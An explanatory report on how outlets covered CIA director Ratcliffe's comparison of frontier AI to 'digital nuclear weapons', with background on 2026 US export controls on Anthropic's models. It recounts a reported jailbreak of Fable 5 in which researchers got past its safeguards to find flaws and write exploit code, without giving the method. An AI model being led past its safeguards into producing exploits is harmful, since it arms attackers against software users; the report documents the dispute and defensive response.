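# How the media reported John Ratcliffe's comparison of frontier AI to "digital nuclear weapons", June–August 2026

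## The US restrictions on AI models in June 2026

On June 30, 2026, John Ratcliffe, the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told a conference in Washington that the capabilities of the most advanced AI models could be called "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosted the conference. Ratcliffe, a former Republican congressman from Texas, has led the CIA since January 2025. Over the following weeks, news outlets in the United States, Europe, Latin America, Russia and Vietnam repeated the phrase and used it in quite different ways.

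In the month before the speech, the US government used export controls to close off access to two commercial AI models, which it had never done before. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Export controls are government rules that restrict sending a technology to foreign countries or people, or giving them access to it.

Much of the world learned of these events, and later of the speech, through wire reports, which are articles by news agencies such as AFP or Bloomberg that other outlets reprint, translate or rewrite. For example, Pakistan's Dawn (2026) and the Miami Herald both ran a Reuters report on the June restrictions under the headline *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, with only small differences in the opening lines. Both versions gave the same account of one government letter, a copy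 of which Reuters had seen.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The sequence began on April 7, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a frontier model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

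Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, and that defenders needed a head start. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Amazon Web Services, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws first.

The Trump administration's first formal response was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. Under that framework, a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which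 models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, the section on the framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. On June 12, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from holding such a model back to selling a public version in less than three months. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release.

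### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. News reports often did not distinguish Lutnick's restriction on foreign nationals' access from the worldwide shutdown, which was how Anthropic complied.

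Lutnick's reasons are less clear, because officials gave several in different places. Reuters reported that his letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy. Its report, published in Nigeria by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), states that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the kind of danger that the regulations require but left out the evidence for it. Anthropic also complained on the night of the order that it had received no specifics.

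The specifics came from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, that is, to have found prompts that got around the model's safeguards. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but had failed to persuade it. The official also gave a reason that had little to do with the jailbreak, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

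The other company was Amazon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the administration's account that Amazon and five other firms had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that there had been any refusal, and said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

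Both sides agree that someone got past a safeguard in Fable 5, but they disagree about how much that person gained. Anthropic gave its fullest answer on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's June 12 statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. Anthropic also gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

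Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check its claim, whereas the officials' claim about the "full" abilities of Mythos reached the public without any comparable test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter to Lutnick that weekend. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was real but its danger was modest, though the government may have known more. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

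Separately from the jailbreak, US officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier report of this concern.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. The department does not have to put a new rule out for public comment first. Kessler told the committee that, unlike licence applications, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

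The law firm Mayer Brown described the two legal grounds for the restrictions in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, which is why the letter mentions China and Russia.

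Mayer Brown's lawyers found the combination new in three respects:

- **The thing controlled.** Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights, the numbers that a developer would have to hand over for someone else to run it. Lutnick's letter appeared to control the model itself.
- **What counts as an export.** Customers use Fable 5 over the internet, and the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the power was missing.
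- **The reach.** The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world.

The lawyers accepted that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they had doubts about the order's legality. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and, in a question central to Anthropic's defence, whether other models still on sale had the same capability.

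### June 26: two limited releases

Lutnick partly relented after two weeks of almost daily talks. In a second letter, dated June 26, he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had led to "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

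Semafor counted more than 100 US companies and government agencies on the list. Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards. It had never been on general sale, and a short list of known users is much easier to vet than the whole public. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass presented the outcome as quick work, saying "In just two weeks, we have worked diligently" to protect both American leadership in AI and American security.

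On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released a new frontier model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of customers. It came in three sizes, the most powerful of which was Sol. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked the company to hold back the wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told the outlet that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol was somewhat less capable than that description may suggest. It found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working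 attack by itself.

No export control applied here, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote of a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported; the first group numbered 20. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. Altman's wording is probably closer to what happened, because a company that wants permission for a wider release within weeks is unlikely to ignore such feedback.

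Altman told staff that the process was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI had made this clear to the government. OpenAI explained in a public statement that this kind of vetting keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. The company accepted it as a short-term step because it looked like the fastest way to a general release.

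### June 30 and after

On Tuesday, June 30, the day of Ratcliffe's speech, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He wrote on X that "a license is no longer required" for either model, in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces. He said that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" contrasts with Trump's order of June 2, which had disclaimed any system of mandatory approval.

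In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and Anthropic reported that it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But Fable 5 would also turn away more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to an older model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. It still objected to how the government had acted, and asked for laws that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

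Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on Wednesday, July 1, so the public still could not use it when Ratcliffe spoke. GPT-5.6 was then open only to customers whose names the government had seen, and it stayed restricted for nine days after the speech. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, after what the company called a green light from the US government's leadership. Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed to get the green light, according to Fortune (2026).

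## What Ratcliffe said on June 30

Ratcliffe spent most of his speech on how the CIA buys, organises and uses technology. The nuclear comparison was a single 40-word sentence about three-quarters of the way through the roughly 2,100-word speech.

The fullest source is the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), which the CIA published on July 16. It differs in places from the remarks Ratcliffe delivered, which reporters quoted. He told the audience that he does not speak in public very often. The list of speeches on the CIA's *News and Stories* page supports this, since the previous entry dates from September 2024, when William Burns was still director.

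### The order of the speech

Ratcliffe began with the Memorial Wall at CIA headquarters, where 141 stars represent officers who died in service, and then turned to recent operations. He said the agency's intelligence had helped American special forces seize President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela less than four minutes after they landed. In June 2025 it had helped more than 120 US aircraft get in and out of Iran to bomb nuclear facilities. In the spring of 2026 CIA officers had searched Iran for a crewman from a downed F-15E fighter. Ratcliffe called that search "technology-enabled" and then introduced his theme, that the nation making the best use of technology "will determine the global future".

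Ratcliffe said that when he became director, he had put emerging technologies "right up there with China as our top priority". This is the only time he named China in the prepared text. He grouped AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together as advances that were changing both economies and war. As an example from the battlefield, he cited an estimate that a Russian recruit who reaches the front in Ukraine survives for an average of 20 to 35 minutes, and he attributed much of this to cheap drones.

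The longest part of the speech concerned the CIA's own reforms. Buying new technology for the whole agency had taken as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA was now moving towards a goal of six months for most purchases, and had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. (The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reported the six-month goal as already met.) A new Office of Corporate Partnerships would give companies a single point of contact.

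Ratcliffe had also turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The Center for Cyber Intelligence had become a mission center, a higher rank within the agency, and took over the old directorate's offensive hacking work, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. Ratcliffe called the center a sword and the new directorate a shield. The CIA (2026) had already announced the new purchasing rules on February 9, and The Record had already reported that the cyber center became a mission center the previous October.

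These details suited the audience, which included many people who sell technology to the government. Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with" and explained how it was becoming a better customer. His host, Amazon Web Services, had a direct interest in this. It was the first major AI developer to agree to provide the CIA with secure cloud computing, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). FedScoop reported that the company also used the summit to launch a programme offering up to $1 billion in credits to intelligence agencies that move their systems to its cloud.

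### The sentence

Ratcliffe listed AI adoption last among the reforms. He said the CIA had to adopt AI widely because the spread of AI tools around the world would "raise the stakes in our competition with our adversaries". He then described conversations with "many of the President's National Security and Economic advisors" about the impact of "these frontier AI models". According to the prepared text, one point from those conversations was that it "would not be misplaced" for people to "refer to their capabilities as akin to digital nuclear weapons".

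Ratcliffe's wording implies that he and the advisers had discussed the comparison. He did not name any adviser, say who had thought of the phrase or claim that everyone agreed with it. His sentence is therefore decent evidence that the comparison had come up among senior officials, but much weaker evidence of a settled government position. Nothing in it suggests that CIA analysts had studied the question and reached this conclusion.

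Ratcliffe also worded the comparison cautiously. He said the description "would not be misplaced," which commits him to less than using it outright. He claimed only a likeness by saying "akin to," and he limited that likeness further with "digital."

Ratcliffe compared the models' capabilities, not the models themselves, to digital nuclear weapons. That distinction had mattered in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much capability the Fable 5 jailbreak had unlocked. An official could consistently think that a capability was as dangerous as a weapon and that a product was fit for sale if it safely blocked access to that capability.

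### The spoken version

Ratcliffe changed the sentence slightly when he spoke. *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, a page from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, reproduces an English news report in which he refers to the president's "other national security and economic security advisors" and says "we're talking about" the models. The prepared text lacks "other" and has "we talked about". A Chinese-language report from the Russian state agency Sputnik, *美国中情局局长：白宫将人工智能视为数字核武器* (2026), also includes "other" and describes the discussions as continuing, so a single reporter's slip is unlikely to explain the difference. With "other", Ratcliffe counted himself among the president's advisers. The present tense suggests that the talks were still going on at the end of June.

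The words just before "not misplaced" are harder to establish. AFP's English report, published in Digital Journal as *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), quotes Ratcliffe as saying "It would be...not misplaced". The dots could mark a pause or words that AFP cut. A Spanish version in the Miami newspaper Diario Las Américas, *Jefe de la CIA define los modelos más avanzados de IA*, has "como ya hemos mencionado" ("as we have already mentioned") in the same place. A translator is unlikely to have invented that phrase, so Ratcliffe probably said something like it.

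If so, the missing words affect whose opinion the comparison seems to be. The prepared text doesn't mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI any earlier, so "As we have already mentioned" would most naturally refer to the conversations with the advisers. The spoken sentence would then present the comparison as the group's, as the written one does. Without those words, a reader of the English quotation could easily take it for Ratcliffe's own opinion. The CIA's text is labeled "as Prepared for Delivery", so only a recording or a full transcript could settle what he said.

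In the rest of the speech Ratcliffe kept close to his script. The differences in the reports by FedScoop, The Record and Insurance Journal, and in GovCIO Media's *AI Center Stage in New Federal Science, Intelligence Initiatives*, are mostly small additions for emphasis:

| Subject | Prepared text | Delivered remarks | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of new technology on war | "rewriting the reality of conflict" | "rewriting the reality of conflict and asymmetric warfare" | GovCIO Media |
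| The CIA's future | "future success is going to depend on technology" | "all of our future successes are going to depend on technology" | FedScoop |
| Rivals | "our competition with our adversaries" | "our competition with all of America's adversaries" | Insurance Journal |
| What affects US advantage | "every algorithmic decision, every byte of data" | "every algorithmic decision" | The Record |
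| Human judgement | "only people can decide which path to follow" | "only people can decide which is the right way to go" | Insurance Journal |

A more substantive difference is that GovCIO Media reported Ratcliffe as indicating that the CIA would use Amazon's $1 billion programme, which he does not mention in the prepared text. FedScoop cites Amazon as the source for the same plan. Either Ratcliffe added a remark about it on stage or GovCIO Media attributed to him an announcement made by Amazon, his host.

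### Which capabilities he meant

Ratcliffe never specified which AI capabilities he had in mind. His remarks just before he turned to AI suggest he meant hacking. He spoke of attacks on critical infrastructure and warned that even "the greatest kinetic power in the world", meaning the country with the strongest conventional forces, could find its adversaries in charge if it failed to protect its command-and-control systems. Hacking was also the capability that had worried officials throughout June.

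But the sentence directly before the comparison is about competition with other countries, and Ratcliffe argues throughout the speech that technology will decide which of them leads. He may have meant that frontier AI, like the atomic bomb, gives its owner an advantage over everyone else. He leaned towards this meaning when he repeated the comparison on December 5 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Associated Press, reports that he recalled the strategic advantage nuclear weapons had given the United States for decades.

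The two readings are reasonably compatible. The hacking abilities of the new models probably prompted the comparison, and Ratcliffe used it to make a point about national power, though his December remarks cannot prove what he meant in June.

### The argument around the comparison

Several hundred words before the comparison, Ratcliffe said that adversaries "work to steal and manipulate America's advancements for their own ends". He said President Trump and his team were determined to stop them and had repeatedly turned to the CIA for protection. In this account, the danger comes from foreign rivals who get hold of American technology or catch up with it.

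Right after the comparison, Ratcliffe said he could not predict how fast AI would advance or how far it would go, but he promised that the CIA would do everything possible to "deliver top tools to our officers". The agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", he said, because a risk-free approach to emerging technology "doesn't exist". "We have to move fast," he added. "We have to be aggressive."

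Ratcliffe compared frontier AI to "digital nuclear weapons" but concluded that the CIA should not hold back from using it. His reasoning is coherent if rivals will acquire these capabilities whatever the CIA does, because an agency that waits would then fall behind. But the conclusion fits awkwardly with the comparison, because a serious mistake with a nuclear weapon may be impossible to correct, unlike a bad software purchase. Ratcliffe could answer that he was talking about the tools his officers use, not about how companies should build or release frontier models. In that case, the comparison explains why AI is important to the CIA but not how to handle it.

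Ratcliffe had already expressed this enthusiasm for AI as a working tool in January 2025. In his opening statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he called technology "both a tool and a target" for the CIA, and his examples of tools ranged from spy gadgets to the large language models its analysts were already using (Ratcliffe, 2025).

Ratcliffe came closest to setting a limit on AI near the end of the speech, when he said that good intelligence would always need good judgement and that people would still choose the direction. He was describing the work of an intelligence service, and did not say which decisions an AI system should never make or how the CIA would keep people in charge of them.

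### What he left out

In the prepared text, Ratcliffe did not mention export controls, although Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on the day of the speech, or the report by Amazon's researchers that had helped set off the June restrictions. He did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, or discuss whether companies should delay the release of powerful models or whether the government should approve them first. The technology companies he named were SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell, all as partners or as firms whose leaders he had invited to the CIA.

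Ratcliffe also did not mention arms control, such as treaties, inspections or limits agreed with China. He said nothing about loss of control, the possibility that an AI system might act against the wishes of the people running it. He gave no evidence for the comparison, such as a test result, an incident or an estimate of the damage a model could do.

These gaps are weak evidence of his private views. The Commerce Department handles export controls, and a speech to technology suppliers was an unlikely place to announce a policy on treaties. Ratcliffe may well have been thinking of the June restrictions, since he said "these frontier AI models" without having mentioned any earlier in the text, as if his listeners would know which ones he meant. He could also have departed from his script. But Bloomberg, FedScoop, The Record and GovCIO Media all quoted the delivered remarks, and none reported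 him mentioning licences, Anthropic or a slower pace of development, any of which would have been news that afternoon.

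## Coverage in the United States: a story about reorganising the CIA

Most American reporters who covered the speech wrote about how the CIA buys and organises its technology. AFP's English report, which Digital Journal published the same evening, put the comparison with nuclear weapons in its headline. Among the American outlets discussed here, only a survivalist website also did so, in a headline that was wrong.

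The American focus on the reorganisation is easy to understand. FedScoop, GovCIO Media and several of the other outlets write for federal technology officials and the companies that sell to them, and those companies have a financial interest in how long a CIA purchase takes. Ratcliffe had written the speech for the same kind of audience and gave the reforms far more time than the comparison. His appearance was also news in itself, as several reporters called his remarks "rare" and the Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) described the speech as his first major public one as director.

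### Where the comparison appears

Two of the six reports in the table below are second-hand. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) condenses FedScoop's article, and *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026), on the government contracting site ExecutiveGov, summarises a Federal News Network article. Insurance Journal reprinted its report from Bloomberg.

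| Report | Opening subject | Nuclear comparison | Context added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Record | Changes in how the CIA uses and pursues technology | Third paragraph | Ratcliffe's promise in 2025 to make the agency less averse to risk, especially because of China |
| Insurance Journal | Faster use of AI and quantum computing | Second paragraph | The Pentagon's use of AI in combat |
| FedScoop | Reorganised technology and purchasing offices | None | Amazon's credits for agencies that move to its cloud |
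| GovCIO Media | AI in medicine, electricity and intelligence | None | Energy Secretary Chris Wright's remarks at the same summit |
| SC Media | Reorganised technology offices | None | Nothing beyond FedScoop's |
| Bennet | Reorganised offices and faster purchasing | None | An invitation to register for an intelligence conference |

FedScoop and GovCIO Media left out the comparison but had clearly paid attention to that part of the speech, because both quoted Ratcliffe's promise of top tools for CIA officers, which comes in the next sentence. Bennet, who was summarising another outlet's article, quoted that whole sentence but may never have seen the one before it. The word "nuclear" appears once in GovCIO Media's article, where Wright is talking about power for data centres.

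Leaving the comparison out was defensible, because it was one cautious sentence that announced no policy, and Ratcliffe offered no evidence for it. But it meant that FedScoop didn't report that the president's security and economic advisers had been discussing commercial AI models in these terms, which was arguably the most revealing thing Ratcliffe said that day. SC Media didn't report it either, because its writer was working from FedScoop.

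The Record handled the speech best. Its reporter, Martin Matishak, led with the reforms, as Ratcliffe had, and quoted the comparison accurately a little further down. However, he wrote that Ratcliffe "emphasized" the potential and the risk of frontier models. That word is too strong for a single sentence, and the prepared text mentions only the models' "impact". Like Bloomberg, he also left out the conversations with the advisers, which are the best reason to think that other senior officials shared Ratcliffe's view. The comparison therefore looks like his personal view in both reports.

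Three more outlets opened in much the same way. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, published *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which Government Executive reprinted on July 6. Its headline and summary line both come from the passage after the comparison, where Ratcliffe argued for moving fast. The Washington Examiner began with his plans to speed up an agency "known for being slow to adapt to the times". MeriTalk, another site about government technology, began with the number of purchases the CIA had completed.

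None of the six reports in the table mentions the June export controls, which had been major news for more than two weeks when Lutnick lifted them on the day of the speech. Bloomberg discusses Anthropic, but only the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The Record and Bloomberg both include the phrase "digital nuclear weapons" without explaining which models had alarmed officials, or why.

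### The reforms in the headlines

The reports gave most of their space to faster purchasing. The old process involved up to 24 months of buying and at least nine months of security checks. These add up to 33 months, which is presumably where The Record and GovCIO Media got their "nearly three years". Ratcliffe said in his prepared text that the process "often took three years or more" and that the technology was out of date by then.

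To shorten this, the CIA had introduced a new purchasing framework in February. According to the CIA's announcement, it brought in central vetting of suppliers, simpler approval of IT systems, and a quicker route for prototypes. Ratcliffe told the summit that the agency was also handing decisions to the people closest to each problem. FedScoop named Chief Procurement Officer Effie Fragogiannis as the official in charge and described the framework as still "nascent".

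Reporters disagreed about whether the CIA had reached its six-month target. GovCIO Media and The Record wrote as if it had. Bloomberg and Bennet treated six months as a goal, as Ratcliffe had in the prepared text.

Another reason for caution is that the CIA had announced the framework less than five months before the speech. If it took effect then, any purchase started and finished under it had taken less than five months, while slower ones were still under way. Early results from a new system nearly always look quick for this reason. It would take another year or so to find out how long a typical purchase takes.

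The other prominent figure was nearly 400 acquisitions. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe said the CIA had made them "in just 6 months". FedScoop counted them from the framework's launch, and MeriTalk reported that the CIA had completed them under the framework in the past six months. These accounts do not quite agree, because the framework was less than six months old. Some of the purchases may have come before it, or Ratcliffe may have rounded the period up.

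A count of purchases is weak evidence of speed. Buying 400 small software licences would be a much smaller achievement than buying 400 agency-wide systems, and none of the six reports gives the value of the purchases or the number from an earlier period. Ratcliffe said only that so many purchases would previously have taken several years. The reports also quote nobody who could check his figures independently, such as a supplier or a congressional auditor.

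The new Directorate of Mission Systems is harder to describe in a headline. The directorate it replaced had handled offensive hacking and open-source collection, which gathers intelligence from publicly available material. Neither FedScoop nor the prepared text explains where the open-source work went. Bennet wrongly wrote that the new directorate would not handle "offensive cyber or intelligence operations". Intelligence operations are a much broader category than open-source collection.

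Ratcliffe also described an "aggressive data sprint", in which the CIA was putting its records into standard formats, connecting separate collections, and training officers to use the results. GovCIO Media linked this to the spread of AI tools through the agency, though Ratcliffe did not present it as an AI project. The link is plausible, because an AI system that cannot search the agency's files is of little use to an analyst.

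The Center for Cyber Intelligence got more attention on September 8, when CyberScoop, a sister site of FedScoop, reported on a conference speech by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis (Otto, 2026, *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). Ellis said the agency's strengthened cyber intelligence had enabled special forces to find and seize Maduro. In June Ratcliffe had talked about the Maduro raid and the cyber center's new status in different parts of his speech, without connecting them. Ellis therefore gave an example of what the cyber reform had achieved, which Ratcliffe had not done, although this too is the CIA's own account.

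Some of these reforms were already public by June 30, so the comparison with nuclear weapons was newer and more suitable for a general newspaper's headline.

### Bloomberg's joined quotation

Bloomberg's report changed what Ratcliffe said more than any other, although its quotations from him in the passage below are accurate. In its second paragraph, as Insurance Journal reprinted it, Ratcliffe warns that rivals are also pursuing AI and likens its capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" that are "rewriting the reality of conflict".

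Those two phrases are a little over 900 words apart in the prepared text. The second appears early in the speech, where its subject is "Advances in AI, quantum, and biotech" and Ratcliffe's example is the drones in Ukraine. The nuclear comparison comes later, after the whole passage on the CIA's reforms.

Reports of the delivered remarks make it unlikely that Ratcliffe departed from his text and joined the phrases himself. GovCIO Media quotes the longer version he used on stage, which ends with "and asymmetric warfare", and reports that he was describing AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. FedScoop applies the end of the phrase to "emerging technologies like artificial intelligence and quantum computing". Neither report mentions a second use of it. Bloomberg almost certainly joined the phrases when writing or editing its story.

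Bloomberg's sentence combines two of Ratcliffe's remarks and changes their meaning a good deal. When he said that technology was rewriting conflict, he was describing something already happening, and his example was the drones in Ukraine. His comparison of frontier models to nuclear weapons was about what the models are capable of, and he did not claim that anybody had used one as a weapon. Combining the remarks makes the "digital nuclear weapons" seem to be in use already, as if the drones were evidence about frontier models.

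Bloomberg also widened the comparison. Ratcliffe applied it to "these frontier AI models", a small group of systems, but the "its" in Bloomberg's sentence refers to AI in general. Most AI has nothing like the hacking ability that worried officials in June. The sentence also omits quantum computing and biotechnology, which Ratcliffe had included among the technologies changing war.

The rest of the article makes a military reading more likely. It covers the use of AI in US operations against Iran, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and Trump's AI memorandum for national-security agencies. It then describes revised Pentagon principles on choosing targets, which would let AI initiate an action while a person monitors it. People currently initiate these actions themselves. This is useful background on military AI, but someone who has just read about digital nuclear weapons rewriting conflict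 will probably assume that Ratcliffe meant AI on the battlefield, although his speech points more towards hacking and national advantage.

In Bloomberg's defence, Ratcliffe did say that AI was helping to rewrite the reality of conflict, as it was first on his list of technologies doing so. "Likening" also makes clear that the weapons are a comparison. The problem is the words "that are". Bloomberg could have avoided it by writing that Ratcliffe likened frontier models' capabilities to digital nuclear weapons and said separately that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were changing war. Other outlets also repeat a wire report's wording, and by July 1 the Russian technology site CNews was attributing the "rewriting" phrase to Ratcliffe as a statement about AI alone.

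### SHTF Plan's "AI-powered" weapons

A much cruder change appeared on SHTF Plan, a website for people who prepare for the breakdown of society. *CIA Issues AI-Powered Nuclear Weapons Warning* (Slavo, 2026) began by reporting a CIA warning that "artificial intelligence-powered digital nuclear weapons" could increase rivalries between "already warring nations".

Ratcliffe had compared the capabilities of AI models to nuclear weapons. He had not warned of AI-powered nuclear weapons, which would presumably be real warheads with AI somewhere in their controls. Slavo also turned Ratcliffe's "competition" with adversaries into rivalry between countries at war, and presented one official's remark as a warning from the whole agency.

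The article's second paragraph is more accurate than its headline. Slavo quotes the comparison correctly, keeping both "akin to" and "not misplaced", and mentions that Ratcliffe was citing discussions within the Trump administration, a detail The Record and Bloomberg had both left out. A careful reader could use this paragraph to correct the headline, but many people who see a headline never read that far.

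This mistake is easy to make because "digital nuclear weapons" can sound like a type of nuclear weapon. When Ratcliffe repeated the comparison in December, Enikos told its Greek readers that the analogy was about strategic power, not actual nuclear weapons run by AI. No American report in the table gave a similar explanation.

### Little American comment

General searches for the phrase found no American editorial about it, no commentary by outside experts and no statement from a member of Congress, though a targeted search of opinion pages and congressional records might find some. The Record and Bloomberg both reported the comparison without asking a specialist in AI or nuclear weapons whether it made sense.

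Members of Congress were interested in the underlying issue. Four of them had sent Lutnick their questions about the export controls in June, and a House committee questioned Kessler in July. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had made a claim at least as alarming as Ratcliffe's. As Slavo recounts, Warner told a hearing that the head of the National Security Agency, Joshua Rudd, had described Anthropic's Mythos 5 breaking into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The New York Times reported on June 23 that this account "simplified" controlled tests in which the agency was using AI to look for security flaws, not carrying out real attacks. But Warner spoke before Ratcliffe's speech, so he was not responding to it.

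The phrase probably drew little reaction partly because much of the trade press left it out and the CIA did not publish the prepared text until July 16, more than two weeks after the speech. Ratcliffe also attached no proposal to it, so politicians had little to support or oppose.

He repeated the comparison in a more prominent setting on December 5, in a conversation with the Fox News journalist Bret Baier at the Reagan National Defense Forum. He was now discussing the technology race with China and the global balance of power rather than purchasing. According to Enikos, he argued the United States was ahead of China in the most powerful models but acknowledged that China had narrowed the gap in some areas.

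## The AFP report in Europe, Latin America and Vietnam

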